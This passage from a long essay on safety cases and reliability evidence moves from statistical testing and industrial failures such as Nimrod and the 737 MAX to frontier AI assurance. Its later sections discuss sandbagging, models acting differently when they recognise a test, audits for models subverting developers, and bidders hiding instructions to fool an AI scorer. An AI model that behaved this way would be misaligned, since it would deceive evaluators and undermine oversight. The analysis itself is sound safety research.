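Assessors have much less evidence about the model itself. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) observes that nobody understands in detail how a foundation model works. Assessors therefore have to rely on random tests and attempts to trick the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby think "deliver very low confidence". It would be absurd to start from a probability of 0.5 that the bid scorer has no faults, since every language model sometimes makes mistakes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes the same point about the software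 in self-driving cars. Such software may still be safe enough, but an assessor needs a prior belief about how often it fails, rather than about whether it ever does.

### Assuming as little as possible

Bayes' theorem requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could honestly provide one. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which needs only a partial belief. For example, an assessor might be 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below some figure and have no opinion about the rest. Infinitely many complete priors fit that belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the tests.

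Suppose the limit for the bid scorer is one failure in 1,000 bids, and the assessor is 80 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. The worst prior that fits this belief puts the whole 80 percent at exactly one in 10,000. It puts the other 20 percent just above one in 1,000, where a bad scorer has the best chance of passing. After 3,000 clean trials, her confidence that the scorer is within the limit rises from 80 to about 98 percent:

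0.8 × 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ / (0.8 × 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.98

Suppose she can say only that she is 80 percent confident the rate is below the limit of one in 1,000. The worst prior then puts the good scorers just under the limit and the bad ones just over it. Both kinds pass the tests about equally often, so no number of clean trials is guaranteed to raise her confidence above 80 percent. To learn from tests under this method, she must start with some belief that the scorer's rate is well below the limit.

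Evidence reused from another setting has a similar limit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that has completed 200 driving scenarios without failure in a new operating domain. In the numerical example, confidence in its safety is 0.844 without any evidence from the old domain. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain raises it to about 0.899, and then the gain levels off at a value that depends on the assessor's prior assumptions. More driving in the old domain can't make up for not knowing how similar the two domains are.

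In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini writes that in practice strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on what one could justifiably believe beforehand. The method is valuable because it makes that dependence visible. A losing bidder can ask where the 80 percent came from, which is much more useful than asking whether 3,000 is a large number.

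### What every such figure assumes

All these calculations treat the tests as a random sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much less reliable at one site than at another, because people use it differently. Old bids may be a poor sample of next year's bids, especially once companies know that a model reads them. A company that hides an instruction in its bid is looking for an input that makes the model fail, so a failure that is very rare among ordinary bids could happen every week. The trials also have to be independent, and ten thousand slightly reworded copies of one bid may count for little more than one trial.

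The system must stay the same as well. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as evidence for a reliability claim only if they were run on the same version of the software. If the company behind the bid scorer's model updates it every month, the testers have a month to collect their 3,000 trials before they must start again or argue that the update changed nothing important. The system must also behave the same in tests as in use, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test.

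Finally, the test depends on experts noticing the failures. If they catch only half of the bad scores, 3,000 apparently clean trials support a failure-rate limit of one in 500 instead of one in 1,000. If they share the scorer's bias toward well-known companies, they will miss every failure of that kind, however many trials are run.

### Estimating rare failures in language models

Testers may be able to avoid the 3/*p* rule with language models. An ordinary test shows only whether a system passed or failed. A language model calculates a probability for every fragment of text it might write next, and a tester with access to these probabilities can work out how likely the model was to write something harmful even if it didn't. If a harmful answer consists of three fragments and the model gives each a probability of one in 1,000, the tester can calculate from a single prompt, without running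 a billion trials, that the answer has a probability of one in a billion.

That gives the probability for one prompt, but a certifying body wants to know about all the prompts that people will send. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, compares ways to estimate failure rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion across a range of inputs. One approach searches for inputs that make the unwanted output likely, tests them more often than they would normally occur, and corrects for the oversampling. Another studies the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to extreme cases. Both did better than random testing, and the search did best. But the models were tiny, with at most four layers, and the unwanted output was a single fragment of text.

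*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, deals with larger models and more realistic harms, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. The researchers measured how likely each prompt in a sample was to produce the harmful behaviour. They found that the highest probability in a sample grows in a regular way as the sample gets bigger, and they used this pattern to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. Their forecasts worked for sets up to about 1,000 times the size of the sample.

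If this holds up, a developer who tests 10,000 prompts could learn something useful about the system's behavior on ten million. The forecast still depends on the pattern continuing beyond the range anyone has checked. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation when engineers did it from bug repairs. The forecast also covers only prompts like those in the sample, so it wouldn't account for a new trick that spreads among users next month.

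### Which claims about the bid scorer are within reach

Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rough scale for failure rates, which they admit is speculative. They suggest one in 1,000 for weak assurance, one in a million for modest assurance, one in a billion for the strong assurance that aircraft need, and one in a trillion for AI that might threaten human survival. If a test of the bid scorer takes one second, including the time to judge the result, 3/*p* clean trials would take 50 minutes, 35 days, 95 years and 95,000 years respectively. So Yampolskiy and Yao are right that nobody could establish by testing alone that a system is safe enough when its failure might kill everyone.

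The bid scorer needs much less, and the department can reduce the requirement further by adding separate protection. British nuclear regulators told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add protection that would keep the plant safe even if the software failed that often. Showing that a system meets a limit of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, which is possible but expensive if experts have to check every score. The official who reads each ranking provides some separate protection, but probably less than it seems, because a plausible wrong score is likely to fool the official too.

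A particularist can therefore defend a modest certificate for the bid scorer mainly with evidence about that system, if the tests resemble real bids and the experts can recognise a bad score. To defend a much stronger claim, she would have to explain why a system of this design should fail as rarely as she claims, and most of what people know about that comes from other systems.

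## When safety arguments written for one system have held and failed

Some British industries have used safety cases for decades, and a few of those cases have failed badly. The best-known failure involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before and had rated the risk of such a fire as tolerable.

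### What went wrong with the Nimrod

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. In the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he blames three design changes. Engineers fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979, and made in-flight refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. Fuel probably overflowed during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped into a compartment that should have stayed dry, where the duct ignited it.

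The safety case contained several false statements about this part of the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists them as a warning to people who write new ones:

| Statement in the safety case | The facts |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the area | The area had neither |
| The duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
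| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006 |

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. It left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", including hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct. According to Haddon-Cave, the company deliberately hid the scale of these gaps from its customer when it handed over the work in 2004. QinetiQ, the defence company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's project team, which hadn't read them carefully, later rated H73 as tolerable. Army Technology reported that the team's leader said afterwards that the team should have graded an explosion in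 the compartment higher than "improbable".

The engineers listed a fire from the duct as a hazard but never analysed it properly. They missed the most likely source of fuel altogether, although people had already seen fuel escape during refuelling and re-enter the aircraft further back. The reviewers should have caught these mistakes but didn't. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

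Haddon-Cave thought the work on the safety case was careless because everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", having flown successfully for 30 years. That record was much weaker evidence than it seemed. If a hidden fault destroyed one aircraft in the fleet every 50 years on average, the fleet would still have a 55 percent chance (*e*^(−30/50)) of going 30 years without such a loss. The clean record was therefore less than twice as likely without the fault as with it. The aircraft had also changed during those years, and the air force was using it much more heavily by the late 1990s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

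An engineer could have corrected the statements in the table without a general theory of evidence, by looking inside the compartment or asking the people who maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss, few of whom knew that the safety case existed. This gives particularists some support, because evidence about the Nimrod itself would have exposed the errors. But it also means that an outsider can learn very little from the existence of a safety case.

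### A reactor protection system with a good record

Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor on the English coast, has generated electricity since 1995. Its primary protection system is a set of computers that shut the reactor down if measurements such as temperature and pressure cross fixed limits. The software was unusually large for such a job, at about 100,000 lines, and critics doubted that anyone could show it was reliable enough.

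As part of the operator's case, analysts who hadn't written the software used a mathematical tool to compare it with its specification. Others checked that the instructions in the computers' memory chips matched the program the analysts had studied, and testers ran the system through many simulated emergencies. The target was no more than about one failure in 10,000 demands. A second protection system, built from magnetic components instead of computers, also guards against the more common faults.

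There is no public record of the protection system failing to shut the reactor down when it should have, but reactors seldom need an emergency shutdown. If Sizewell B had needed 60 of them in 30 years and all had worked, the 3/*p* rule would support only the claim that the failure rate is below one in 20. We would expect this record if the safety case is right, but it falls far short of confirming the target. The main reasons to trust the system are still the analysis, the tests and the backup.

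The system also has an easier job than most software. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that nuclear engineers define a protection envelope, a set of limits on quantities like pressure and flow, so that the computers don't have to track in detail what is happening inside the core. It is much simpler to show that a computer detects when the pressure is too high than to show that it correctly tracks the state of the reactor.

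British nuclear inspectors also have power over the safety case. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the standard site licence requires an adequate safety case that identifies the conditions and limits needed for safety. Operators must also review each plant's safety, normally every ten years. When a company proposes a new type of reactor, ONR examines the claims, arguments and evidence before deciding whether to accept the design. In 2009 inspectors objected that the computerised control and protection systems of a French design, the EPR, were too closely connected, and the designers added a backup that doesn't use computers.

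### The same mistake under a common standard

Civil aircraft makers work largely to common standards, yet Bloomfield and Rushby say that failures of modern aircraft also come from the stage at which engineers identify hazards and write safety requirements to address them. This counts against blaming the Nimrod disaster, as a methodist might, on letting each project write its own argument.

The main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. When the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The software did roughly what its designers had asked for, but they hadn't dealt adequately with sensor failure.

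The Nimrod and the 737 MAX went through very different approval processes, and hazard analysis failed in both. A common standard can require engineers to analyse every hazard, but someone still has to identify the hazards of each particular aircraft.

### Studies of safety arguments

Two famous disasters and one reactor can't show how often safety cases are wrong, so researchers have also examined the arguments themselves. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight searched three industrial safety cases for faulty reasoning. They found a significant number of fallacies, many of the same kinds, and drew up a list for developers and regulators to check against. An obvious example of a fallacy to look for would be concluding that the Nimrod had no serious hidden faults because it had flown for 30 years.

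Three safety cases are a very small sample. Even if all three contained fallacies and the researchers had picked them at random, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that more than about 37 percent of safety cases contain fallacies. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion, so we can't infer from the study how many of the systems were unsafe. The study does show that companies can produce flawed safety cases without noticing.

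Reviewers who can't reliably spot a weak argument by reading it might prefer to calculate how much confidence it deserves. Rushby (2017) mentions that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for doing this, some using networks of probabilities and others using formal theories of evidence. The inventors had usually supported each method with an example in which it produced a sensible result, but Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also produce implausible ones. They concluded that the methods need much more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to approve a critical system.

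Suppose a crude method averages engineers' confidence that they have dealt with each of 100 hazards to an aircraft. If they are 99 percent confident about 99 of them but have done nothing about the last, which could destroy the aircraft, the average is still 98 percent. A better method would expose the neglected hazard if it was on the list, but no formula can reveal a hazard that nobody wrote down.

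NASA also commissioned a broader review of the field. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) began with twelve examples of how people use assurance cases, a category of arguments that includes safety cases. *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), by the same researchers, draws on a survey of more than 50 publications and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It lists seven benefits that people claim for these arguments, with evidence for and against each. The list clarifies which claims to test, such as whether writing an argument makes engineers notice gaps in their evidence. But surveying publications and interviewing practitioners can't show that systems with safety cases have fewer accidents than similar systems without them.

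### Leveson's objection

The engineer Nancy Leveson, who had run the experiment on 27 versions of a program with John Knight, argued in 2011 that safety cases are inherently prone to confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away the rest. Leveson wanted engineers to assume instead that the system is unsafe and try to find out how it could cause an accident.

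An experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960 illustrates the bias. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, tried sets like 8, 10, 12, and became more confident each time Wason said the set fitted. The actual rule was that the numbers had to increase. A student could have discovered this by trying 1, 2, 10, which breaks the guessed rule but fits the real one. Only six students gave the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

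The Nimrod safety case seems to be just what Leveson feared. Haddon-Cave listed self-fulfilling prophecies among a dozen common faults of military safety cases, because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. In his speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) also warned about the diagrams many engineers use, which put the conclusion that the system is safe at the top and the reasons underneath. He had seen some that were yards long, and thought their complexity gave people false comfort.

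Yet Haddon-Cave also called safety cases "invaluable" and told the ministry to keep them. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" and have the services write them instead of outside contractors, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, proposed that the writers should argue that the risks are under control, and say where they still need to do more, instead of arguing that the system is safe. (The Military Aviation Authority still calls the documents safety cases.)

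It is hard to tell how much of the blame for the loss of the Nimrod belongs to the format. People who were sure the aircraft was safe could have filled in a hazard checklist just as carelessly, and the ministry was going through years of cuts and reorganisation. Leveson can reply that a document whose purpose is to show safety encourages people to assume it. Her view is plausible, but no one has tested it by giving similar teams the same system and asking some to argue that it is safe and others that it isn't.

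### Looking for defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have tried to answer the charge of confirmation bias with a stricter kind of safety case, which they call Assurance 2.0. Its central requirement is that the justification for a safety claim be *indefeasible*, a term Rushby (2017) uses in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*. This means the assessors should have looked so thoroughly for reasons to doubt the claim that they can't imagine any new information that would change their minds.

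Developers and reviewers record each doubt as a defeater and attach it to the part of the argument it threatens. For the claim that a suppression system protects the Nimrod's dry compartment, one defeater would be "there is no suppression system there". Somebody then has to investigate. If the doubt is wrong, the reasons for rejecting it stay in the safety case, where another reviewer can challenge them. If it is right, the developers must change the design or the argument, or state openly that they accept the risk.

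Under Assurance 2.0, engineers should also ask how much more likely a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. By this test, the Nimrod's 30 years in service look like weak evidence. Whenever engineers infer a claim from smaller ones, they must state and defend their reason for thinking the smaller claims are enough. For example, showing that they have dealt with each hazard on a list proves little unless the list is complete. Toulmin's warrants serve the same purpose, though they can be left unstated.

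Recording defeaters, or doubts about a safety case, is a good reply to Leveson because it makes finding faults part of the job. But a team can still record fifty trivial doubts and miss the one that matters, and reviewers may approve the case without reading any of them. No one has shown that systems assessed this way have fewer accidents, and such evidence would take many years to collect.

### When evidence about one system is reliable

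These cases and studies suggest seven conditions under which a certifying body can reasonably rely on evidence about a single system. Some of these conditions are better supported than others.

The best supported is a *reasoned list of failure modes*, a list of the ways the system could cause harm with an explanation of why it should be complete. The Nimrod and the 737 MAX were approved in different ways, but both lacked an adequate analysis of the failure that destroyed them. However, we mostly learn about a missing hazard when it causes an accident, so nobody knows how many systems have run for years without trouble on an incomplete list.

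The Nimrod also provides strong evidence for a *fixed configuration*, because changes to its design created the danger. Any later change should therefore reopen the safety case. AAPWG, a British working group on ageing aircraft, advises that an aircraft that has been modified or in service for some time will probably need a new hazard analysis of every part.

The system should also have a *narrow operating domain*. Sizewell B's protection system has one simple task in one plant. The Military Aviation Authority says that in civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline can each make a separate safety argument because airliners operate in a stable, well-understood setting. Military aircraft do such varied and dangerous work that their operators need a single safety case covering all of it. This evidence is only moderate, because narrow systems are usually also simpler,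 and either feature could explain their success.

Another condition is that developers *state and support their generalisations*. The 30-year argument failed because nobody asked whether past flights were good evidence about future ones. Greenwell and colleagues' study gives this condition some further support, although the study is small and concerns bad arguments rather than accidents.

Reviewers must be able and willing to refuse approval. QinetiQ's approval was worthless because its staff hadn't read the reports, whereas British inspectors got a backup system added to a reactor. Under aviation standards, according to Rushby, someone other than the developer must check the work on 33 of the 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software, and on five of the 26 for the least critical category he lists. These examples are fairly good evidence for independent review, but we can't tell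 from them how many accidents it prevents.

The evidence for an *active search for defeaters* is the weakest. Experiments like Wason's show that people neglect evidence against their own guesses, and the Nimrod's engineers appear to have done the same. That makes the condition sensible, but there is little direct evidence that recording defeaters makes systems safer.

Finally, there must be *monitoring that can withdraw the certificate*. The Nimrod fleet's fuel leaks and the ruptured duct were clear warnings, but nobody used them to reopen the safety case. The full safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, but only after the second crash. Both examples strongly support monitoring, and they also show that collecting data is useless if nobody is ready to act on it.

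People arrived at a rough evidence criterion like this list in the order Chisholm recommended, by first studying particular successes and failures. A certifying body can use it to decide what evidence to look for, but not how much is enough. A few cases also don't show that a system which meets all seven conditions will be safe.

### A system that screens for eye disease

Some AI systems come close to meeting these conditions. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The system decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the photographs.

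The system's operating domain was narrow, since the FDA authorised it only for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. The company froze the software before its main trial, so the results applied to the version the FDA assessed. In 819 patients with usable results, the system caught about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91 percent of the others. The company had set minimum targets of 85 and 82.5 percent in advance. It paid for the trial, but an independent centre judged which patients had the disease, using more detailed images than the system received, and the FDA could have refused to authorise the product.

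The obvious failures are missing the disease and referring healthy people. A less obvious one is that a patient with a clear result may believe her eyes are healthy, although the system doesn't look for glaucoma. An analysis of the software alone could overlook this, because the harm depends on what the patient does next. Bloomfield and Rushby cite researchers who used Leveson's method of hazard analysis, which covers people and organisations as well as machines. The researchers applied it to an AI system that monitors drug prescriptions and a face recognition system used in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

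A case like this is weakest where it generalises from the trial to other clinics. When Google tried a different retinal screening system in Thailand, the system rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Other image classifiers have failed less visibly. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. One network achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 on new images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but only 0.82 on images from another hospital. Networks could also tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Since pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another, a network could score well partly by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

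To check whether the trial results still hold, clinics could send a random sample of cleared patients to specialists. If a fifth of the patients have the disease and the system performs as it did in the trial, about 35 out of every 1,000 patients it clears will have it. If the specialists found it in 70 per 1,000, the system would be catching only about 73 percent of cases, and the regulator would have good reason to suspend the certificate. Without such a sample, a clinic might not learn that the system had missed a case until the patient began to lose her sight.

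The bid scorer meets fewer of the conditions. Its task is narrow, but the company that supplies its model may change the model without notice, and bidders have a motive to look for inputs that fool it. Its scores are also harder to check than the eye classifier's results, because experts may disagree about which bid was best, while specialists can examine a patient's eye to see whether the classifier was right. Lee and colleagues point out that assessors of such systems often can show only that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which were never certified themselves.

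## Whether case-specific evidence holds for frontier AI models

The bid scorer does one job, but the model inside it may also write software, search the web and answer medical questions for millions of other people. Before releasing such a model, its developer has to judge whether it is acceptably safe for nearly any use. A frontier model lacks the narrow operating domain and short list of ways to fail that the eye-disease classifier had. Developers still argue that particular frontier models are safe, and researchers have tried to structure these arguments as safety cases.

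### Three arguments for releasing a model

Suppose people worry that a new model will help someone with little technical skill attack a power grid. The developer might argue that the model couldn't give useful help even without safeguards, which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call an inability argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. If the model could help, the developer might make a control argument, that safeguards such as filters on its answers prevent it from doing so, or a trustworthiness argument, that it consistently behaves well. The evidence for a trustworthiness argument is mostly the model's behaviour in tests.

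Inability arguments hold that a model is too weak to be dangerous. They are the simplest, since a model that can't do something harmful needs no filter to prevent it. Goemans and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers largely relied on them. Developers can no longer do so for some of the strongest models, at least in cybersecurity. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level in that area. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this means that with the right tools and access the model could find new security flaws and work out how to attack secure systems without a person guiding each step.

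The inability argument is still worth following in detail because developers can use it for weaker models and for other dangers, and because the other two arguments have the same problem of generalizing from test results to real use.

### From a test score to a claim about cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that releasing the model would create no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide attacks into conventional ones, which resemble known attacks, and novel ones. Nobody can write tests for attacks nobody has imagined, so the developer promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues admit that the harm might come faster than the developer could react, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

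For conventional attacks, the developer describes specific dangers, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a person without expertise might use the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must examine at least the easiest attacks that could do serious harm, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

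Testers can't test the model on a real power grid, so they give it proxy tasks. In the template, these are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The developer needs to show that the model doesn't raise a beginner to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. To learn what score an apprentice would get, testers should ideally give the puzzles to people who have only internet search to help them.

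Finally, the testers have to show that a low score reflects a lack of ability rather than too little effort on their part to bring the ability out. A model often does much better with well-chosen prompts, a web browser, software that lets it work in many steps, or extra training on examples. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

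Most of the premises in this argument concern more than the model under test:

| Premise | Does it generalise beyond this model? |
|---|---|
| The model scored below an apprentice's level on the puzzles | No |
| The testers brought out its full ability | Partly, because they judge their effort by what has worked on similar models |
| A model that could help with a real attack would do well on the puzzles | Yes |
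| The people who set the apprentice's score resemble real attackers | Yes |
| A model that can't help with easy attacks can't help with harder ones | Yes |
| The developer would notice a novel attack and stop it in time | Yes |

Some of these premises have weak support. Language models can solve problems that most people find hard but fail at ones that people find easy, so ranking tasks by how hard people find them may be a poor guide to how hard they are for a model. Goemans and colleagues also assume, without giving evidence, that they have considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and that too little effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score might be too low.

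How much a low score is worth depends on how often the tests miss a model that has the dangerous ability. Let *H* mean that the model could give a beginner real help, and *L* that it gets a low score. Suppose an assessor thinks beforehand that *H* has a 30 percent chance of being true, and that every model without the ability gets a low score. If the tests miss one capable model in ten, then

P(*H* | *L*) = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04

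If they miss half of the capable models, the answer is about 0.18. The assessor can't find the miss rate by studying this model, because she doesn't know whether it has the ability. She has to learn the rate from models whose abilities she has established another way.

### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think that most safety arguments for frontier AI start too late. Engineers begin a safety case with the first design decisions and maintain it until the system goes out of use. Much of the work on frontier AI concerns only whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and not just because they don't crash when someone tests them. (The criticism doesn't apply equally to everyone. According to *Safety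 cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.)

Feakins and colleagues also criticise how developers identify hazards. One influential framework considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the harm reaches that level. Engineers normally identify possible sources of harm first, then estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. An assessor who starts with a severity threshold may never examine a fault that looks minor now but could become serious in a more capable model.

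The cyber template also has a gap in its treatment of novel attacks. Feakins and colleagues object that it goes straight from evidence to the claim that the model poses no such risk, with no argument connecting the two. The missing argument matters because a plan to watch for novel attacks doesn't show that the model can't enable them.

In established industries, engineers can also use regulations and standards to work out what a system must do. Feakins and colleagues think one of the hardest problems for frontier safety cases is the lack of agreed obligations from which to derive such requirements. This gives some support to the methodists.

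Feakins and colleagues illustrate a better process with a model that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The developer can't remove every relevant document from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a further safeguard for requests that still get through. Someone with the authority must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. This would produce a better record than a set of tests at the end. But AI developers often have to test a model to find out what a change in training did, whereas an aircraft engineer can predict fairly well how a thicker part will change the strength of a wing. Evidence from earlier stages therefore helps only if people also know something general about how training affects models.

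### How developers vouch for their own models

Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model, reporting its tests and the company's conclusions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers areas including chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. It concludes overall that Opus 4.8 doesn't advance the frontier of capability beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Two months later, in July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties and was not more capable overall than Fable 5, an earlier model that Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk.

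Comparison makes sensible use of what people already know, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. Small increases in risk can also add up. If tests can show only that each new model is no more than 10 percent riskier than the one before, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original (1.1¹⁰), even if every comparison was sound. Statisticians see the same problem in drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it replaces. Anthropic reduces this problem by testing each model afresh and comparing new models with its most capable one.

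OpenAI announced a more ambitious aim in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said structured safety documentation should be compulsory before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. It acknowledged that making this documentation as rigorous as that for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard, because models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability.

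The proposals partly answer the complaint that safety arguments start too late. Under them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should review their training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. But the proposals cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator thezvi thought that carrying them out in full would be a great improvement but wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

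*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required each model to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI still decides whether its own models pass these reviews.

Outsiders are beginning to check some of the claims. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. As ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. In thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, there are more details of Apollo's work. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims:

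- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- If a model did reason about subversion, people could detect it.

The first three claims concern particular models and their history. But a clean result on the second or third means little unless the fourth is true, and the fourth depends on how well detection methods work in general.

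These assessments fall short of certification, since none of the four organisations will state that a named model is acceptably safe for a stated use. Apollo will publish its findings, but it can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. Evaluators who work inside a company may also become too friendly with its staff. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in September the law professor Lilian Edwards called a similar plan at Anthropic "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

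### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pressure gauge, a language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo reported that, during an experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent.

Taken alone, that rise would be a fairly small problem. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the remaining tests, it fails as often as in real use, at a rate *q*. Testers will then see failures at a rate of only (1 − *a*)*q*. By the 3/*p* rule, ruling out a real failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000/(1 − *a*) clean tests:

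| Share of tests the model recognises | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 20.6% | 3,800 |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

Nobody knows *a*, because the 20.6 percent counts only cases where the model's written output expressed suspicion of a test, and the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they think is asking. The researchers changed only the identity they presented to the model across identical tasks. The effects were small on average, but answers to employees of AI labs tended to be more cautious. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that in newer models this "is actually no longer visible". A drop in how often models mention tests may therefore mean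 that they recognise fewer of them or just that they write about it less.

Two measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than other recent models did, but results from Petri, an automated testing tool, indicated the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. It may have had good reasons, but a developer that can choose between conflicting measures needs to explain its choice to outsiders.

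One remedy is to study real use. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt replied that sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Before release, the closest substitute for real use is use by the developer's own staff. But Transluce found that the models were more cautious with these people, which is a problem for this approach.

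### One model with three time horizons

A common measure would help outsiders compare models, and METR's time horizon is one of the best known. It is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, however, METR arrived at three incompatible time horizons for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and warned that the figures weren't robust.

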